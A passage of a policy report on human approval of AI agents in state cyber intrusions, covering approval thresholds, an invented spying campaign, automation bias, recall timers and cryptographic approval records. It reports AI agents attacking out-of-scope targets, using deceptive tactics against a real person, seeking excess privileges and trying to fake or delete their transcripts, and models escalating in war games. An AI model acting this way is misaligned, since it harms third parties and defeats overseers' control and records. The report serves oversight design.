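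A spring fixes the mine's target profile, but an agent's profile may exist only as a sentence in ordinary language, which the AI model interprets anew in each situation. Moyes suggests prohibiting profiles that change during use, because a commander could not foresee what the weapon would strike. Applied literally to intrusions, this would rule out any agent that works out its own targets from a goal. A drafter could get most of the benefit by requiring that ordinary software, which the agent cannot edit, hold the list of networks it may enter. The AI model would decide the rest, such as which folder to search first.

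A list of forbidden places, such as hospitals, is a useful extra check on where an agent goes, provided that officials approve each operation as if the list might fail. Moyes objects to relying on such a list for weapons. The law presumes that an object is civilian unless there is evidence to the contrary, and a weapon that spares only what it recognizes makes civilians responsible for being recognizable. Commanders might also use such a weapon in places they would otherwise avoid. The method works no better on networks, where a clinic's records may sit on a rented server that looks like any other.

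Moyes also points out that errors accumulate as a system repeatedly applies force. A hypothetical agent that misjudged one organization in 50 would have about a 45 percent chance of making at least one mistake in 30 intrusions. He argues that a system should need a new human decision before each new attack, and that commanders should not merge separate objectives into one. For intrusions, this means limiting how many organizations one approval covers.

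### How often cyber operations escalate

The rule covers escalations as well as targets. Scholars usually use "escalation" to mean a worsening conflict between states, not just a serious step within one operation. Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, largely accept a definition used by Martin Libicki, in which a conflict escalates when it becomes more intense or wider and crosses a threshold that at least one participant considers significant. The victim's view therefore counts as much as the intruder's, and an agent could escalate a conflict without detecting any sign of it.

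Cyber operations have rarely escalated. Cato Institute researchers counted 272 operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016 and found that only 89 drew a cyber response within a year. Of those responses, 54 were minor, such as defacing a website, and retaliation generally matched the original operation in severity. However, the print version of the study also gives 89 as the number of disruptive operations in the data, so one of the two counts may be a mistake. The data also omit operations that never became public, and they end before the 2017 NotPetya attack.

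Healey and Jervis usually side with the pessimists, but they agree that no state had answered another state's cyberattack with conventional force by the time they wrote. They think cyber operations can even relieve pressure in peacetime. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off airstrikes that might have killed 150 people but let a cyber operation against Iranian computers go ahead. Iran did not respond violently. Erica Lonergan, writing for the Atlantic Council, also finds little empirical evidence that cyber operations cause escalation. But analysts at the Institute for Defense Analyses call the claim that such operations calm crises an extrapolation, because the studies behind it did not test what cyber operations do during military confrontations.

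Healey and Jervis expect the calm to hold only under conditions like those of recent decades. In an acute crisis, they argue, the incentives reverse. A government that expects war has a reason to use its cyber weapons early, because they work best as a surprise, and its rival has a reason to suspect any intrusion it finds. An approval that was harmless in a calm period could therefore become dangerous once a crisis began.

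One Just Security article attributes past restraint in cyber operations partly to human operators who could pause, redirect or abort them. It predicts that states will still have reasons for restraint, but that AI agents will make attacks on military systems more frequent and will fail in ways that people understand less well. Lohn adds that more attacks make it more likely that one will cross a threshold by accident, and that a victim who tolerates one intrusion may not tolerate the tenth. He also sees a possible benefit, because if AI makes cyberattacks easier, an angry government may be more likely to retaliate with one than with missiles.

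There is little direct evidence about how AI models behave in a conflict. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, played national decision-makers. All five tended to escalate, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. These models are several generations old, and they were setting policy in a simulated world rather than working inside a network. The results are a reason to test current agents, but they are not enough to predict what those agents would do.

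The historical record supports light approval requirements for ordinary spying, which seldom provokes a strong response. It gives much less support for letting agents decide when to escalate, because the restraint it shows came from people making those decisions.

### Software that went further than its makers intended

Stuxnet and NotPetya are the best-known cases of state malware that spread beyond its intended targets. Neither was an AI agent, but both ran without human decisions once released.

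The security company Symantec traced about 12,000 Stuxnet infections to five organizations where the attackers had first introduced it, all with a presence in Iran. By 29 September 2010, Symantec estimated that Stuxnet had infected about 100,000 computers, roughly 60 percent of them in Iran, and the company had seen signs of infection from more than 155 countries. Stuxnet was designed to damage only a narrow set of targets, but it infected a very broad range of computers. A rule that required approval only for damage would have allowed the tens of thousands of infections outside Iran without anyone's approval.

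NotPetya's makers released it through an accounting program widely used by companies doing business in Ukraine. Those companies included the local offices of multinationals, and the malware spread from there through their worldwide networks. The shipping group Maersk estimated its losses at $200 million to $300 million. Rosneft, the Russian state oil company, also reported an attack on the day of the outbreak. The usual figure of $10 billion for the total damage is a rough estimate from a White House assessment that *Wired* reported in 2018.

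An AI agent might do better than either program, since it could notice that it had left Ukraine and stop. It might also do worse, by finding routes that a fixed program would miss. Either way, one approval of software that copies itself leads to an unknown number of intrusions. An approval should therefore state whether an agent may copy itself and where, and every copy should be subject to the same limits.

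### When an agent should have to ask again

A drafter could require a fresh approval at several moments during an operation, each with its own cost.

Entry into a new organization is the strongest candidate for required approval, because it is fairly easy to define and usually creates a new victim. The GTG-1002 operators already kept this decision for themselves. The main objections are that a useful opening may close while the agent waits for approval and, as Lohn notes, that contact with the agent can alert the defenders. Planners can reduce both problems by approving the ministry's likely suppliers in advance. If the agent cannot safely ask about an organization that wasn't approved in advance, it would have to stay out.

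Whether an agent needs approval to pass through an uninvolved third party's systems is harder to decide. States routinely route operations through other countries and organizations to hide their origin, so requiring approval for every such step could produce more requests than all the other requirements combined. Much of this traffic does the third party little harm. But the third party may be an ally or a hospital, and investigators may blame it for the attack. One workable rule is to approve in advance the use of servers that the state owns or rents, and to require a new approval before the agent breaks into anyone else's.

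There is also a strong case for requiring a person's approval before an agent moves from reading a target's systems to altering them. American policy already makes this distinction. SecureWorld's *Trump Memo Lets Private Firms Hack Back at Cybercriminals* (2026) reports that the August 2026 memorandum separates surveillance operations from operations that disrupt or destroy. Research on defensive agents also supports the distinction. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports a finding by Knack and Burke that irreversible actions need explicit limits on who may authorize them. The approving official might consider the questions in President Obama's 2012 directive, which, according to the Cato Institute paper, made officials ask whether a conventional operation would work better and whether a cyber operation might expose other spying.

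Every intrusion alters something, if only a record of who logged in, so it is hard to say which changes should need approval. Lohn observes that experts disagree about what counts as an "effect" and that states may like the vagueness because it lets them deny having caused one. A policy could require approval for any change that the system's owner would notice or could not easily undo, and the original authorization could list the small changes needed to get in. This rule would still not cover operations that do serious harm only by reading data, such as copying a list of informants.

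Targets in protected sectors, such as hospitals and nuclear command, justify approval at a higher level than other targets. These requests should be rare, so the added burden is small. But approval may be too weak a safeguard. Ee and colleagues would keep agents out of nuclear command systems altogether, and rules could likewise forbid them to alter anything in a hospital. A minister's approval may be enough for an agent to read a hospital's files or pass through its network. In any sector, an agent that cannot tell what it has reached should stop.

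Once a victim discovers an intrusion, it can retaliate, publish or set a trap, so whether the intruding state should stay, leave or strike back becomes a political decision. Discovery may also become more common. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* warns that agents working at full speed are almost certain to alert the victim. But an agent may not know it has been seen, and contacting its operators at that moment could give the defenders more evidence. A drafter could avoid that risk by having the agent stop and withdraw without asking whenever it detects a response, and by requiring approval only to stay or return.

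Approvals should also expire. The Red Cross has argued, in a statement that Moyes quotes, that judgments about an attack must be made reasonably close in time to it and that the assumptions behind them must still hold. Stuxnet's makers set it to stop spreading after 24 June 2012. With expiry, a state may lose access that took months to gain because an official was slow to renew the approval. Renewal can also become a formality. Given what Healey and Jervis say about crises, drafters should also make existing approvals lapse when a serious crisis begins with the target state, whatever their expiry date.

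### An invented campaign

The following campaign and its figures are invented to show how many decisions each approval rule would require. A state sends 40 AI agents into 30 organizations in a rival country (ministries, state companies and their suppliers) for 90 days to learn that country's position on sanctions. The agents use an average of 200 machines in each organization.

The agents find reasons to enter 12 organizations that are not on the list. Four hold information that the officials want. The other eight, including a hospital and an electricity company, are useful only as a way to reach somewhere else. The agents would use 20 machines in each of the 12. Five times, an agent proposes to change data. Defenders notice the agents in three organizations. After 45 days, when the first approvals expire, the agents are still working in 18 organizations.

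Under the strict line, a person approves every machine. Under the middle line, a person approves every organization, including those the agents only pass through. Under the loose line, one approval covers "the government and its suppliers" until the end of the campaign, and the agents must ask again only before they alter data or enter a protected sector. To keep the comparison simple, approvals are renewed by organization under both the strict and the middle line.

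| Decision | Strict | Middle | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 30 listed organizations | 6,000 | 30 | 1 |
| Four new organizations with wanted information | 80 | 4 | 0 |
| Eight organizations on the way, two of them protected | 160 | 8 | 2 |
| Proposals to change data | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| What to do after discovery | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Renewal after 45 days | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Total | 6,266 | 68 | 8 |

The strict line produces about 70 requests a day. At ten minutes each, which is within the range for the GTG-1002 operators, reviewing them would take nearly 12 hours a day. A few officers working in shifts could manage that if the requests arrived evenly, but they probably would not. If all 40 agents asked at once and one officer was on duty, the last would get its answer after 6 hours and 40 minutes. The wait would remove many of the agents' advantages, and most of the requests would concern machines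 that no official had reason to worry about.

The loose line requires people to make eight decisions in three months, including the most dangerous ones, so it is better than no rule. But the agents would enter ten organizations that nobody had chosen and decide for themselves what to do when defenders found them.

The middle line needs 68 decisions, fewer than one a day. An official could spend an hour on each and still have time for other work. The total depends mainly on how many unlisted organizations the agents ask to enter. If there were 120 instead of 12, the middle line would need 176 decisions, or about two a day, and officials would have good reason to question the campaign's planning. The number of agents doesn't directly affect the total, because approvals are tied to organizations. If each approval also had to name the agent, 40 agents and 30 organizations could require up to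 1,200 approvals without protecting anyone better.

The middle line therefore suits spying campaigns like this one. For an operation meant to cause damage, the strict line is more reasonable, because the state would usually need to disable only a few machines and a mistake about any of them could be serious.

If the agents had to keep silent, the state would give up more under the middle line. The agents could still enter the 30 listed organizations, but not the other 12. They could make none of the five proposed changes, and they would have to leave the 18 organizations where they were still working after 45 days.

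## Making the approval a real decision

In the invented campaign, the middle line requires officials to make 68 decisions in 90 days. That number is manageable, but an officer could still sign all 68 requests without reading them. An approval is a real decision only if the approver has time to consider the request, enough information to judge it, the power to refuse it, and personal responsibility for the answer.

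### What an approver needs

An approver can have plenty of time and still learn nothing from a request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports about AI agents and users' files. In 31 of them, the agent asked for permission by showing a command but not its effect. One prompt looked routine, but approving it would have run whatever code another file contained.

A request that shows only a network address would be just as hard to judge. The approver needs to know who owns the system, what the agent would do there, and whether anyone could undo it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions, recommends stating in every request whether the action can be undone.

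Most of this information would come from the agent. The agent in the GTG-1002 campaign overstated its findings, and a defender could plant false material to mislead an agent about which system it has reached. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Google DeepMind work on anticipated attacks meant to tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries. Someone should therefore confirm who owns a sensitive target, using a source the agent did not supply.

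The approver must also be able to refuse without being penalized. An officer whose promotion depends on how many networks the unit enters has a reason to approve. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends a reviewer who does not benefit from the approval, so an intelligence service could give the job to a legal or policy office outside the operating unit. The Singapore Consensus says an agent should resume only after an explicit, recorded decision, so a busy officer's silence counts as a refusal.

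A named person must then answer for the decision, since "approved by the duty desk" doesn't identify anyone. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, blames weak human control partly on states' failure to say what the human is for. She lists possible purposes, such as preserving accountability, stopping the system in an emergency and slowing decisions down, and wants states to assign each one to particular people. Whoever sets the workload should also be held responsible. If a commander launches 40 agents and assigns one officer to review them, the officer's bad approvals are largely the commander's fault.

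An inspector can check whether approvers still make real decisions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them, and tracking whether the reviewer disagrees with the agent less over time. In the invented campaign, an inspector could add four false requests to the 68 real ones, such as a request to enter a clinic in which the agent calls the clinic a government supplier. Four requests are too few to calculate an error rate, but an officer who approved any of them would have to explain why.

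### When requests outrun approvers

The figure of 68 is based on agents asking only about new organizations, changes to data, discovery and renewal. Suppose a cautious government instead makes its agents ask before every significant step, and each agent asks three times an hour. The 40 agents would then send 120 requests an hour. At five minutes each, an hour's requests would take 600 minutes to review, which would keep ten approvers working without a break. Covering the whole day in eight-hour shifts would take 30 people, before allowing for weekends and leave. A single approver would have 30 seconds for each request. Over 90 days the agents would send 259,200 requests, about 41 times as many as under the strict line.

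More approval requests can make an operation less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited budget that each request draws on. It found that safety was highest when the software sent reviewers only some of an agent's actions.

A commander who has one approver instead of ten can run only four agents, let the others wait, or reduce the number of requests. Reducing requests takes the least effort, and the easiest way to do it is to grant a standing approval. Programmers have already made this choice with their own agents. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by June 2026 about half of the active users of its command-line tool had written rules that allow commands in advance, and many of these rules in effect allowed any command. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described giving up on reviewing what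 agents did because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. Army Cyber Command's governance board also grants standing approvals, though it at least does so deliberately.

### What a standing approval must contain

A standing approval can be a real decision, because officials make it before the operation starts and can spend days on it, but it must specify who and what the agents may touch. An official who approves only a category has left the choice of targets to the agent, by the test that In den Bosch recorded in Geneva. The table applies this to the invented campaign.

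| What the approval must state | Example |
|---|---|
| Who is responsible | A named minister, and three named officials who take further requests |
| Targets | The 30 listed organizations; agents must ask about any other |
| Actions | Reading and copying material about sanctions; no changes beyond the small ones needed to get in |
| Numbers | 40 agents, no copies, and at most 12 further organizations before the minister reviews the whole campaign |
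| Period | 45 days, or until a crisis with the target state begins |
| Basis | The tests and intelligence the minister relied on |
| Default | The agent stops if it gets no answer or cannot tell what it has reached |

People are not very good at writing such rules. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested people's responses to an agent that sometimes tried to do more than its task required. Some participants approved or refused individual actions, while others wrote rules in advance. In an initial sample of 94 people, the rule-writers blocked 25 percentage points less of this overreach than the others did. Only 16 people in that sample wrote rules, so the true gap could plausibly be from 10 to 40 points. When an overreaching action reached the rule-writers as a request, they approved it 66.8 percent of the time, against 40.3 percent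 for people who approved actions one by one. The study does not claim that writing rules made people careless, because the rules had already filtered which requests they saw.

Lawyers and intelligence officers would probably write better rules than these participants, but they would also miss things. An officer could compare a sample of completed actions with the approval each day without slowing the agents down. A standing approval could also lapse after repeated violations. Claude Code's automatic check returns decisions to a person if it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session. In an intrusion, repeated blocks might mean the officials had misunderstood the target when they signed the approval.

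### Experiments on trust in automated advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. Anthropic's August 2026 article reports one of the largest recent tests. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the test was about. Only 143, or 13.6 percent, refused the dangerous request. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier requests. The lone approver with 30 seconds per request would reach 50 requests in 25 minutes.

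Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most human approvals with its automatic check, which blocked 89 percent of the same requests. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Even so, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

Shereshevsky (2026), however, reports no evidence of automation bias in a study of soldiers he ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, which he describes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (abstract reprinted in Bruce Schneier's *AI for Military Support*, 2026). The researchers built a replica of a real targeting aid and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially if the strike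 would cause heavy civilian harm. The gap disappeared when they received more detailed information. Shereshevsky warns that this is one study with clear limitations.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. They then received advice said to come from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9.0 percent. Both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, although some participants may have been confident in their first answer.

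The cadets took the test in 2025, while the public took it in 2022, when fewer people had used AI. Horowitz also told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now." Rejecting good advice can be as deadly as accepting bad advice. Kahn and colleagues recount that in 1988 the crew of the American warship Vincennes rejected their system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner as civilian and shot it down.

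Earlier research is similarly mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four gave specialists tasks from their own field, while many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result. Simulations by the Australian Army Research Centre suggest that people sometimes ignore an AI system's advice completely.

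The type of decision may explain much of the difference. A soldier deciding whether to strike near civilians faces a rare and serious choice, while a tester who has clicked through 60 harmless requests sees the next one as an interruption. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of single permission requests but reject 39 percent of Claude's plans. The comparison is loose, since users may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety. Still, it suggests that officials would think harder about a reasoned request to enter a new organization than about a request to enter the next machine in a long list.

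### Approval in military targeting

Militaries have long kept people in the loop in conditions that leave them little to decide. Bode writes that air defense operators often have only a couple of seconds to authorize fire. They may have nothing useful to do until they suddenly have to decide, and they may not understand how the system reached its recommendation. She connects such problems to the shooting down of three civilian airliners, in 1988, 2014 and 2020, and to two friendly-fire incidents in Iraq in 2003.

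The evidence from Gaza is disputed. The Israeli experiment's paper, as quoted by a reader on Schneier's blog, repeats reports that officers approved targets from an AI system called Lavender in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected confidence levels commanders had accepted in advance. If they are right, the most important human decision was the commanders' standing approval, and the later approval of each target may have added little.

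The number of potential targets has grown with AI. Ukraine's Avengers system can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, according to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, an American national security publication. A single reviewer working around the clock would have about 50 seconds for each. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. Critics at a Washington hearing in September warned that targeting may now move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

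A lack of time apparently did not cause the worst known error of that war, an American missile strike on an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab that killed more than 150 people. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former officials and others familiar with the campaign who blame human analysts. Reviewers would normally have checked the target in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. But the school stood inside a military compound on an old target list, and the reviewers had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite images with older ones. The images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and public business listings included the school. This account relies on unnamed sources, and Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reported that lawmakers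 were still asking in late March whether a person had verified the target. If the account is right, a day or two for review does not help an approver who has outdated information, and the same could easily happen when the target is a network.

### The speed objection

Every check takes time, and a rival may skip them. Another opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that in cyber operations, AI can cut the time needed to observe and analyze a situation almost to nothing, but it cannot make a person decide much faster. By this argument, a state that keeps a person at the decision step works at human speed, while a rival that removes the person works orders of magnitude faster. The article adds that reviewers contribute little unless they repeat the AI's work, which wastes most of the AI's advantage.

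The article supports this with the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first known use by attackers. That time fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. As defenders also get faster, they may close an agent's way in while it waits an hour for a signature. In a war, the side that disables the other's networks first could gain a lasting advantage. A state that follows the rule also cannot see whether its rival does.

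The objection is weaker for spying, which seldom depends on acting within minutes. American security agencies said in February 2024 that Chinese hackers had kept access to some US infrastructure networks for at least five years. In the invented campaign, the 40 agents have a combined 86,400 working hours over 90 days. If each of the 68 decisions held up one agent for four hours, the delays would take up 272 hours, or 0.3 percent of the total. The campaign might also miss opportunities while agents waited.

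The checks can also come before the operation starts. Armies approve target lists ahead of time, and an agent can work through an approved list at full speed. Varying the degree of control within one operation also looks technically feasible. *Policy and Technical Recommendations for Integrating Autonomy into Military Offensive Cyberspace Operations* (Wettstein, 2025) describes a simulation in which one autonomous cyber system ran with three interfaces, one each for approval, supervision and full autonomy.

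Much of the speed argument concerns defense. The Cipher Brief article's main cyber example is a defender who loses because a person has to review a software fix before anyone installs it. That is a good reason to let defensive agents act alone on their own networks, but a poor one for letting offensive agents choose whom to attack. The Cipher Brief's article on Ukraine similarly accepts that Octopus interceptor drones may destroy incoming drones without a person approving each one, but reserves full human approval for slow, high-stakes decisions.

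Speed also does not guarantee success. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. Nearly nine months after the first strikes on Iran, the war had no conclusive outcome. Shereshevsky also warns about volume. Armies used to leave many lawful targets alone partly because they could not find or strike them all, and AI removes that limit. Similarly, when skilled operators were scarce, spy agencies had to choose which networks were worth entering. Requiring human approval would keep some of the pressure on officials to choose.

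The objection still largely holds in open war. An army that wants to disable air defenses minutes before an attack can approve a list of known systems beforehand, but not the systems its agents discover during the operation. A state that followed the rule would have to leave those systems alone, while its rival might attack the ones it discovered.

### Whether agents keep to what people approved

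An approval also has to limit what the agent does, and several tests in 2026 give reason to doubt that it would. In July, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April.

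The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in the same month. It ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times, and in 10 of those runs agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had its misuse filters switched off.

Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* explains that the agents had not escaped, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access. But AISI described one series of actions by Mythos 5 as its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behavior against a real person without specific instructions. The attempts failed and caused no known harm, according to AISI's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026). AISI asked people to interpret the incident with "caution and nuance," as Civil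 Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports.

Newer models do not necessarily behave better. In September, AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation with the model's filters off. According to The Next Web, it carried out an unrequested attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

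These tests are more relevant to states because their filters were switched off, and an agency would also have to remove filters that stop a model from attacking networks. If the agents in the invented campaign left their scope as often as those in AISI's July runs, about three of the 40 would do so. This is an illustration, not a forecast, because one model caused nearly all of the July incidents. AISI also judged the actions against the intended scope of a test, which may have been less explicit than a written approval.

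Agents also overreach in ordinary work. Anthropic describes asking Claude to set up read-only access to billing records. Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control, and an automatic check stopped it. An agent with approval to read one mailbox could make a similar choice and take over the mail server.

These cases strengthen the argument for enforcing the limits of an approval with software that the agent cannot edit. The responsible official should also learn of every attempt the software blocks. Enforcement is easier when the agent runs on the state's own machines and reaches into the foreign network from there. An agent that runs inside the target's network, as ECHOTRIBBLE's would, has to carry its limits with it.

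### Stopping an agent that is out of contact

AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it. The agents had been active from 25 to 28 July, so noticing the problem probably took much longer than stopping it. A state whose agent reports as little as possible would notice even later, and might have no quick way to intervene.

A recall order reaches an agent only if the agent checks for messages. Each check risks detection, and the defenders may be able to block the message. A safer design gives the agent permission that expires at a set time, so that it stops unless it has received a renewal. An agent that loses contact then stops instead of continuing unsupervised. The length of the permission also limits how long an agent can continue after officials try to recall it. If agents need a renewal every 24 hours, a minister who recalls them in a crisis can expect all of them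 to have stopped within a day. If they have only the 45-day approval, some could continue for more than six weeks.

If permissions expire quickly, the state will lose some useful operations to ordinary network failures. The length of a permission could depend on what the agent can do. A week may be acceptable for an agent that can only read files, but one that can shut down equipment should probably need a renewal every few hours, or constant contact.

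The agent must not be able to extend its own permission. The monitoring program that Ee and colleagues would send with it could also track when that permission expires. The operators need to know how many copies of the agent exist, because each copy needs its own timer.

The approval should also state whether an agent ordered to stop must undo its work, give up its access, and preserve a record before it deletes itself. An agent that halts halfway through changing a power company's system may do more damage than one that finishes or reverses the change. Any officer on watch should be able to stop the agent, but only the named approver should be able to let it resume.

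When an agent goes silent, operators cannot tell whether it has stopped or only failed to report. They should therefore rehearse recalls on a test network with some messages blocked, and measure how long the last copy takes to stop.

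## Recording approvals without exposing the operation

Even a government that took every precaution described so far could offer only its own word as evidence. Suppose one of the 30 organizations in the invented campaign discovers the agents, and the organization's government asks whether an official or an agent chose it as a target. The attacking government could settle the question by showing the minister's signed approval, but that document also names 29 other organizations where agents may still be working, so showing it would expose all of them. Cryptography partly solves this by letting a state fix the contents of a secret document now and reveal a small part of it later.

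### What a record has to show

The record has to show that a person with authority approved this particular action before it began, and that nobody has changed the record since.

A digital signature identifies the approver. The official signs with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the key's holder signed exactly this document. Because a signature does not prove that the signer had authority, the state would also need a dated list of officials who may approve intrusions, fixed in the same way as the approvals. Otherwise it could cover up a breach of the rules by giving a junior officer the authority afterwards.

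The approval must also be specific enough to compare with what the agent did. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling AI agents, lists what a signed record of an agent's action should contain, including the action and its time, the person and agent responsible, the policy that applied, and the outcome. If someone had to approve the action, the record should also give the approver's identity, the decision and when it was made. The specification also requires records of refused requests. These would help an inspector, because a file with 500 approvals and no refusals suggests that officials approve whatever they receive.

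A record of approvals doesn't show what the agent did. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) separates evidence that a policy permitted a request from evidence of what the software then did. An official may have approved entry only to the finance ministry, but the agent may have gone on to the central bank. The state therefore also needs a record of actions that links each one to the approval covering it.

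The agent should not write the record of its own actions. Investigators of the Hugging Face break-in found that agents had tried to fake, edit or delete parts of the transcripts (Brömme, 2026, *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*). *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a separate program that signs an agent's requests to outside services, so the agent cannot use its credentials without going through that program. The program writes a signed record of every request it allows or refuses. Each record includes a code computed from the previous record, so deleting an entry breaks the chain of codes.

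A state could run a similar recorder at the point where its agents' traffic leaves its own network. Agents that work inside the target's network, as ECHOTRIBBLE's would, have no such point. They would have to carry the recorder and send its records back before deleting themselves, which would require more of the transmissions the Army wants to avoid.

### Sealing an approval and opening it later

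When an official approves a request, the software first writes the approval in a fixed format. Brömme points out that two systems may otherwise store the same content as different strings of characters, and a later check would fail even though nobody had tampered with it. The software also adds a long random number so that a rival can't guess the contents by trying the name of each of its own ministries with each likely date until the result matches. The official then signs.

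Next, the software runs the signed approval through a hash function, which turns a document of any length into a short code. The widely used SHA-256 function produces a 32-byte code. Changing one letter of the document gives a completely different code, and there is no known practical way to recover the document from its code or to find a second document with the same code. The state publishes the code immediately. This published code is a cryptographic commitment, which lets the state keep the approval secret and later show that it is unaltered.

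Publication also helps to establish the date. An official can write any date on an approval, so evidence of the date has to come from a clock that the state does not control. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes storing records of agents' actions in a public log that independent witnesses countersign. If someone reports a signing key stolen, the time at which the log received each record determines whether it still counts, so a thief cannot make a record count by backdating it. The same rule would stop a state from disowning an old approval by claiming that the official's key was stolen.

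A code in such a log shows that the record existed by a certain time, as Brömme notes, but not when the official made the decision. Proof that the record existed by then is enough for a human-control rule if the agent's permission takes effect only after the code appears in the log.

Publishing a separate code for every approval would reveal how many approvals a state gives. The state can avoid this with a Merkle tree, which is also used in the public logs of website security certificates. Suppose the state has 1,024 approvals, each with its own code. The software joins the codes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 512 codes. It repeats this with the new codes, and after ten rounds a single 32-byte code remains. The state publishes only that code, and changing any approval would change it.

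A year later, the state may want to prove that it gave approval number 700. It hands over the approval, its random number and ten other codes, one for each round. The checker hashes the approval, joins the result to the first code, hashes the pair, and repeats this with each remaining code. If the tenth result equals the published code, the approval was in the original set. The ten codes take up 320 bytes and reveal nothing about the contents of the other 1,023 approvals.

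Doubling the number of approvals adds only one code to the proof, so a state with about a million approvals would need 20 codes, or 640 bytes. Brömme's examples use SHA-512, a cautious choice for records that must last. Its codes are twice as long, so the proof for one of 1,024 approvals would also take 640 bytes.

The minister in the campaign signed one approval for 30 organizations, so opening it to check one organization would still expose the other 29. The state should seal a separate entry for each organization. It could also seal each part of an entry separately, which would let it reveal the approver's office and the time without revealing the intelligence behind the decision.

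A state could exploit this method by sealing an approval for every organization it might ever want to enter. If one of them complained, the state would open the matching approval and keep the rest hidden. Drafters could limit the number of approvals a state may seal in a given period and include unused ones in random checks. If most of the approvals opened in those checks named organizations that no agent had approached, the state would in effect have given a standing approval for a whole category.

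### What random checks can find

Opening a record after a complaint lets a checker examine only one operation. To learn about the others, the checker can pick recorded actions at random and ask for the approval behind each one. If 5 percent of the actions lack approval, each check has a 95 percent chance of finding nothing wrong, and the chance that 60 checks all find nothing is 0.95^60, or about 4.6 percent. Sixty checks therefore find at least one unapproved action about 95 percent of the time. The table gives the results for other shares, assuming a large set of records.

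| Share of recorded actions without approval | Chance that 60 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 99.8 percent | 29 |
| 5 percent | 95 percent | 59 |
| 1 percent | 45 percent | 299 |
| 0.1 percent | 6 percent | 2,995 |

Random checks are good at finding a habit of skipping approval, but they would almost certainly miss a single unapproved entry into a nuclear command network. That one entry would matter more than 50 unapproved entries into trade offices, so a checker should examine every recorded action in a protected sector. This is feasible because there should be few such actions.

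The result also depends on whether the checker samples machines or organizations. In the invented campaign, the agents use 6,240 machines in 42 organizations. Suppose one of the 12 unlisted organizations, where the agents used 20 machines, was never approved. A checker who picks 60 machines at random has about an 18 percent chance of finding the breach. Picking ten organizations at random gives a 24 percent chance with a sixth as many checks, and checking all 42 would certainly find it.

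The checker must choose the sample after the state has published its codes, so that the state cannot prepare the chosen records in advance. A refusal to open a chosen record should count as a missing approval. Otherwise, a state allowed to withhold 5 percent of its records as too sensitive could withhold exactly the 5 percent that lacked approval.

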